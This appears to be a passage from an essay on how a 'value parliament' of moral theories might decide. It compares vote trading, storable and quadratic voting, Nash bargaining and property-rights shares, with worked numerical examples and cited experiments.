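Compensation can sometimes persuade a reluctant delegate. Philipson and Snyder (1996), in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in an Organized Vote Market*, modelled a market in which a specialist directs the trading of votes for money. Whenever anyone buys votes in this market, everyone is better off than without trading. As Casella and Macé explain, the specialist carries out a trade only if every member of the majority offers to sell, and then divides the payment equally among them.

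This protection also causes some worthwhile deals to fail. In an example from Casella and Macé, a proposal is worth 1, 1 and 5 to its three supporters and −4 to each of its two opponents. The opponents would pay up to 8 to defeat it, and the supporters together would lose only 7. But the keenest supporter won't sell for less than 5, so the specialist would have to pay all three 5, or 15 in total. That is more than the opponents would pay, so the proposal passes. The deal could go through if each supporter were paid only what they would lose, but then all three would have a reason to claim a loss of 5.

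Some evidence suggests that it helps to have someone bargain for everybody affected. Casella and Macé describe a 2014 experiment by Casella, Palfrey and Sébastien Turban on committees with a majority of three and a minority of two. When the leaders of the two sides bargained with each other, the committees did better in total than under ordinary majority voting. When members bought and sold votes in an open market, the minority won too often and the committees did worse. The participants paid in money and had only one issue to settle, so a value parliament might not get the same benefit.

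### Giving each delegate a budget of votes

Delegates can also show how much they care without trading votes. If they cast votes in proportion to their stakes, every proposal in the table passes by 5 to 4. But the parliament can't just count whatever stakes they report. If Thrift multiplied all of its stakes by ten, only its rebate would pass out of the three sponsored proposals.

A fixed budget of votes, like the one Ecoffet and Lehman gave their moral theories, prevents this kind of exaggeration. The simplest such system, storable votes, lets voters move votes freely between issues. A voter in a large electorate usually does best by putting all the movable votes on one issue, so the votes show little about how much the voter cares about the others.

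Quadratic voting gives voters a reason to spread their votes. Each voter gets a budget of points, and casting *v* votes on an issue uses *v*² points, so each extra vote on an issue uses more points than the last. With 33 points, one of the three sponsors could cast 5 votes for its own proposal and 2 against each of the others, since 25 + 4 + 4 = 33. If it believes that every extra vote adds equally to its chance of winning, it can't use the points better. Its votes then match its stakes without anyone having to ask what those stakes are.

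In a parliament of three, that belief would be wrong. Suppose Nature expects the other two to vote in proportion to their stakes. It needs only slightly more than 4 votes to pass the reserve, so it casts 4.1, which takes about 17 points. It uses the other 16 to cast 4 votes against the chapel repair and casts none on the rebate. The chapel repair now fails by 6 votes to 5. Nature and Thrift get 3 each and Heritage gets −4, the same as if Nature and Thrift had traded votes without Heritage.

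Under quadratic voting, delegates can also make deals about how to spend their points. Casella and Macé give the example of two voters who agree on two issues but care about different ones. Alone, each would spend 4 points to cast 2 votes on their favourite issue. If each instead casts 1 vote on both issues, each issue still gets 2 votes, but each voter spends only 2 points. This rewards something very like vote trading, and it leaves the pair with more points to use against other voters on other issues.

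A value parliament would also have to decide whether a delegation with 40 seats counts as one voter or 40. One voter with 1,600 points can cast 40 votes on an issue, while 40 voters with 40 points each can cast about 253 in total. Large delegations would therefore want to count as many voters, and any delegation that could split in two would have a reason to do so.

Unlike trading, budgets can help a minority that loses every vote and so has nothing to trade. Suppose a bloc of 60 delegates and a bloc of 40 disagree on five issues, and each delegate has five storable votes. If the larger bloc spreads its votes evenly, it casts 60 on each issue. The smaller bloc can then win the issue it cares about most by casting all 200 of its votes on it.

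This works only if the larger bloc can't tell which issue the smaller bloc will put all its votes on. If it knew, it could put 201 votes on that issue and still have 99 for the other four, where the smaller bloc would have none left. A delegation for animal welfare could hardly keep its priorities secret, so to stay unpredictable it might sometimes need to put its votes on a less important issue.

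### How much better are budgets?

Casella and Macé conclude that trading between voters, whether for other votes or for money, is typically inefficient. They favour budgets, which let each voter shift votes from one issue to another, because these give better results. Jones calls the early claims that trading would end majority cycles and reflect how much voters care "dubious at best".

The best general result for storable votes comes from Casella and the statistician Andrew Gelman, who in 2008 studied large electorates deciding several issues. Each voter gets one ordinary vote per issue and a bonus vote to add to any of them. Casella and Gelman proved that this gives voters a higher average expected payoff than majority voting, however much the bonus vote counts. The proof assumes that neither side of an issue is likely to be larger or to care more, which may not be true of a particular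 agenda.

Casella and Luis Sanchez later tried both systems on about 600 Californians, using four propositions being prepared for the state's 2016 ballot. Some participants had a bonus vote, and others used a simplified form of quadratic voting. Participants also divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each one was to them. Casella and Sanchez then resampled the answers to simulate 10,000 elections under each system.

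Casella and Macé report that the minority won at least one proposition in 30% to 40% of the simulations. On a scale where random decisions score 0% and the best possible decisions score 100%, the two systems scored between 80% and 99%, depending on the details of the simulation. Majority voting scored between 72% and 95%. The new systems did consistently better, but the gains were small because majority voting already scored well. Casella and Macé accept that it's an open question whether such gains justify giving up a rule that voters understand and consider legitimate.

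The simulations gave every participant the same 100 points, so someone who cared strongly about all four propositions counted no more than someone who hardly cared about any. This is a choice of scale, like those philosophers have proposed for comparing moral theories, and a different choice could have changed the scores.

### Bargaining over whole packages

With vote budgets, delegates still decide each proposal separately. Under the Nash rule, which produced Jenny's compromise earlier, they settle the whole agenda at once. They discard every package of decisions that would leave any delegate worse off than having no agreement, then choose the remaining package with the largest product of the delegates' gains.

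The three sponsors' proposals can be combined into eight packages, but only passing all three gives every sponsor a gain. The product of those gains is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Passing the reserve alone gives a higher product, 5 × (−2) × (−2) = 20, because multiplying two losses gives a positive number. The delegates therefore have to discard any package that leaves a sponsor with a loss before they compare products.

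The six proposals can be combined into 64 packages, and three of these benefit every delegate. Passing all six gives each delegate 2 points, for a product of 8. Passing only X, W and T, or only Y, Z and V, gives each delegate 1 point, for a product of 1. A lottery over packages can't raise the product above 8, because each proposal adds 1 to the delegates' combined payoff. That limits the total to 6, and three numbers that add up to 6 have the largest product when each is 2.

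For the same reason, the Nash rule generally favours even gains. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, two parties can either gain 4 each or gain 2 and 6. The totals are the same, but the rule selects the even split because 4 × 4 = 16 is more than 2 × 6 = 12. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the average logarithm of the gains, weighted by credence. So between two parties with equal credence, doubling one's gain exactly offsets halving the other's.

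Because the Nash rule needs no common scale, a delegate gains nothing by multiplying all its stakes by ten. Lloyd discusses an objection to his own approach that also applies here. If someone moves their credence from a theory to a version of it in which everything matters a hundred times as much, it seems that the new version should have more influence, but it gets no more. Lloyd replies that such comparisons between moral theories make no sense. That reply is harder to give to a community facing famine when its delegate has no more bargaining power than the delegate for people who find the whole agenda a minor nuisance.

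The result also depends on what happens if the delegates don't agree. If Nature and Heritage could go back to trading votes with each other, they would get 3 points each without an agreement, and Thrift would get −4. No package or lottery would be better for all three, so the bargain would confirm this result. To protect Thrift, the parliament would have to replace vote trading with the Nash bargain rather than use both.

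Somebody also has to list the options. If the list of sponsored packages left out the one with all three proposals, the delegates could do no better than a lottery among the three pairs, which is worth two thirds of a point to each delegate. Nobody can list a lifetime of decisions, so Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest counting only the plans a person can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily consider her four combinations together. An AI system might be able to decide among millions of plans, so its list would leave out fewer good ones but be much harder for people to check.

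### Owning a share instead of a vote

Casella and Macé evaluated vote trading, but some philosophers think moral theories should be given money and time instead of votes. Lloyd's property-rights approach, like the one Plant defends, gives each theory a share of a person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in it, to use or bargain with. Kaczmarek and colleagues, including Lloyd and Plant, call their version the Moral Marketplace Theory.

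Lloyd's main example is a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours fighting climate change. Lloyd thinks the banker may reasonably divide the money 60 to 40. The property-rights approach gives the same split, because no trade would be better according to both theories. If each theory implies that its own cause does five times as much good per dollar as the other, maximising expected choiceworthiness would mean giving everything to global health, as would following the more probable theory.

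As under a weighted lottery, the delegate for a small theory always has something to offer. Delegates can also agree on an option that neither would have chosen alone, as the opposing gun donors did with Oxfam. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a donor is torn between a theory that favors more births and one that favors fewer, and the delegates for the two theories agree to spend everything on malaria nets. A system of vote budgets could reach the same result only if someone had put malaria nets on the ballot.

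Owning a share also protects cautious theories. Suppose the banker's health theory is so risk-averse that it would accept 36% of the money for certain in place of a 60% chance of getting it all. If failed bargaining led to a weighted lottery, the health theory would make large concessions to avoid it. Lloyd calculates that the Nash rule would then give it only half of the money, despite its 60% credence. If the theory owns 60% of the money from the start, it keeps that share when bargaining fails, so it doesn't need to make concessions to avoid a lottery.

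Lloyd tentatively replaces the Nash rule with one that uses only rankings, partly because the Nash rule can't handle some theories that treat risk in unusual ways. Each delegate lists its theory's favourite among the Pareto optimal outcomes that leave no theory worse off than having no deal. Each then adds the second favourite, and so on, until some outcome is on every list. If three theories rank the outcomes A-B-C, C-B-A and B-A-C, their delegates settle on B in the second round. In both of the table's cases, only one package of whole proposals qualifies, so this rule gives the same results as the Nash rule.

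When a rule counts places in a ranking, the result can depend on how finely someone divides the options. Suppose only two theories are involved, with the rankings A-B-C and C-B-A, and they again settle on B. If someone replaces C with three slightly different versions of it, the first theory may rank the options A-B-C1-C2-C3 and the second C3-C2-C1-B-A. They now settle on C1. A delegate that could add variants to the list could therefore pull the compromise towards its own side.

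Property rights don't remove the problem of non-traders. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that two representatives will make a deal whenever it benefits them both, but their worked examples each involve only two theories, so nobody is outside the deal. For yes-or-no decisions, Lloyd gives each theory a tradable chance of deciding, equal to its credence. As under proportional chances voting, trading those chances in pairs would bring the three delegates with six proposals down to 0, although all three together could agree to pass everything and get 2.

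Dividing the money doesn't solve this either if one delegate's project harms the others. Suppose each of the three sponsors owns a third of the town's budget and can pay for its own project without asking anyone. Each sponsor gains 5 points from its own project, so all three go ahead. If each project takes 2 points from each of the other delegates, everyone ends up with 1, the same as under the best rules in the table. If each takes 3 points instead, everyone ends up with −1.

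No two delegates can escape this by contract. If Nature and Heritage both agreed to cancel their projects, each would give up 5 points and save only 3. If all three delegates agreed, each would still give up 5 but would save 6. So even when the delegates own their shares outright, they need a deal that includes everyone.
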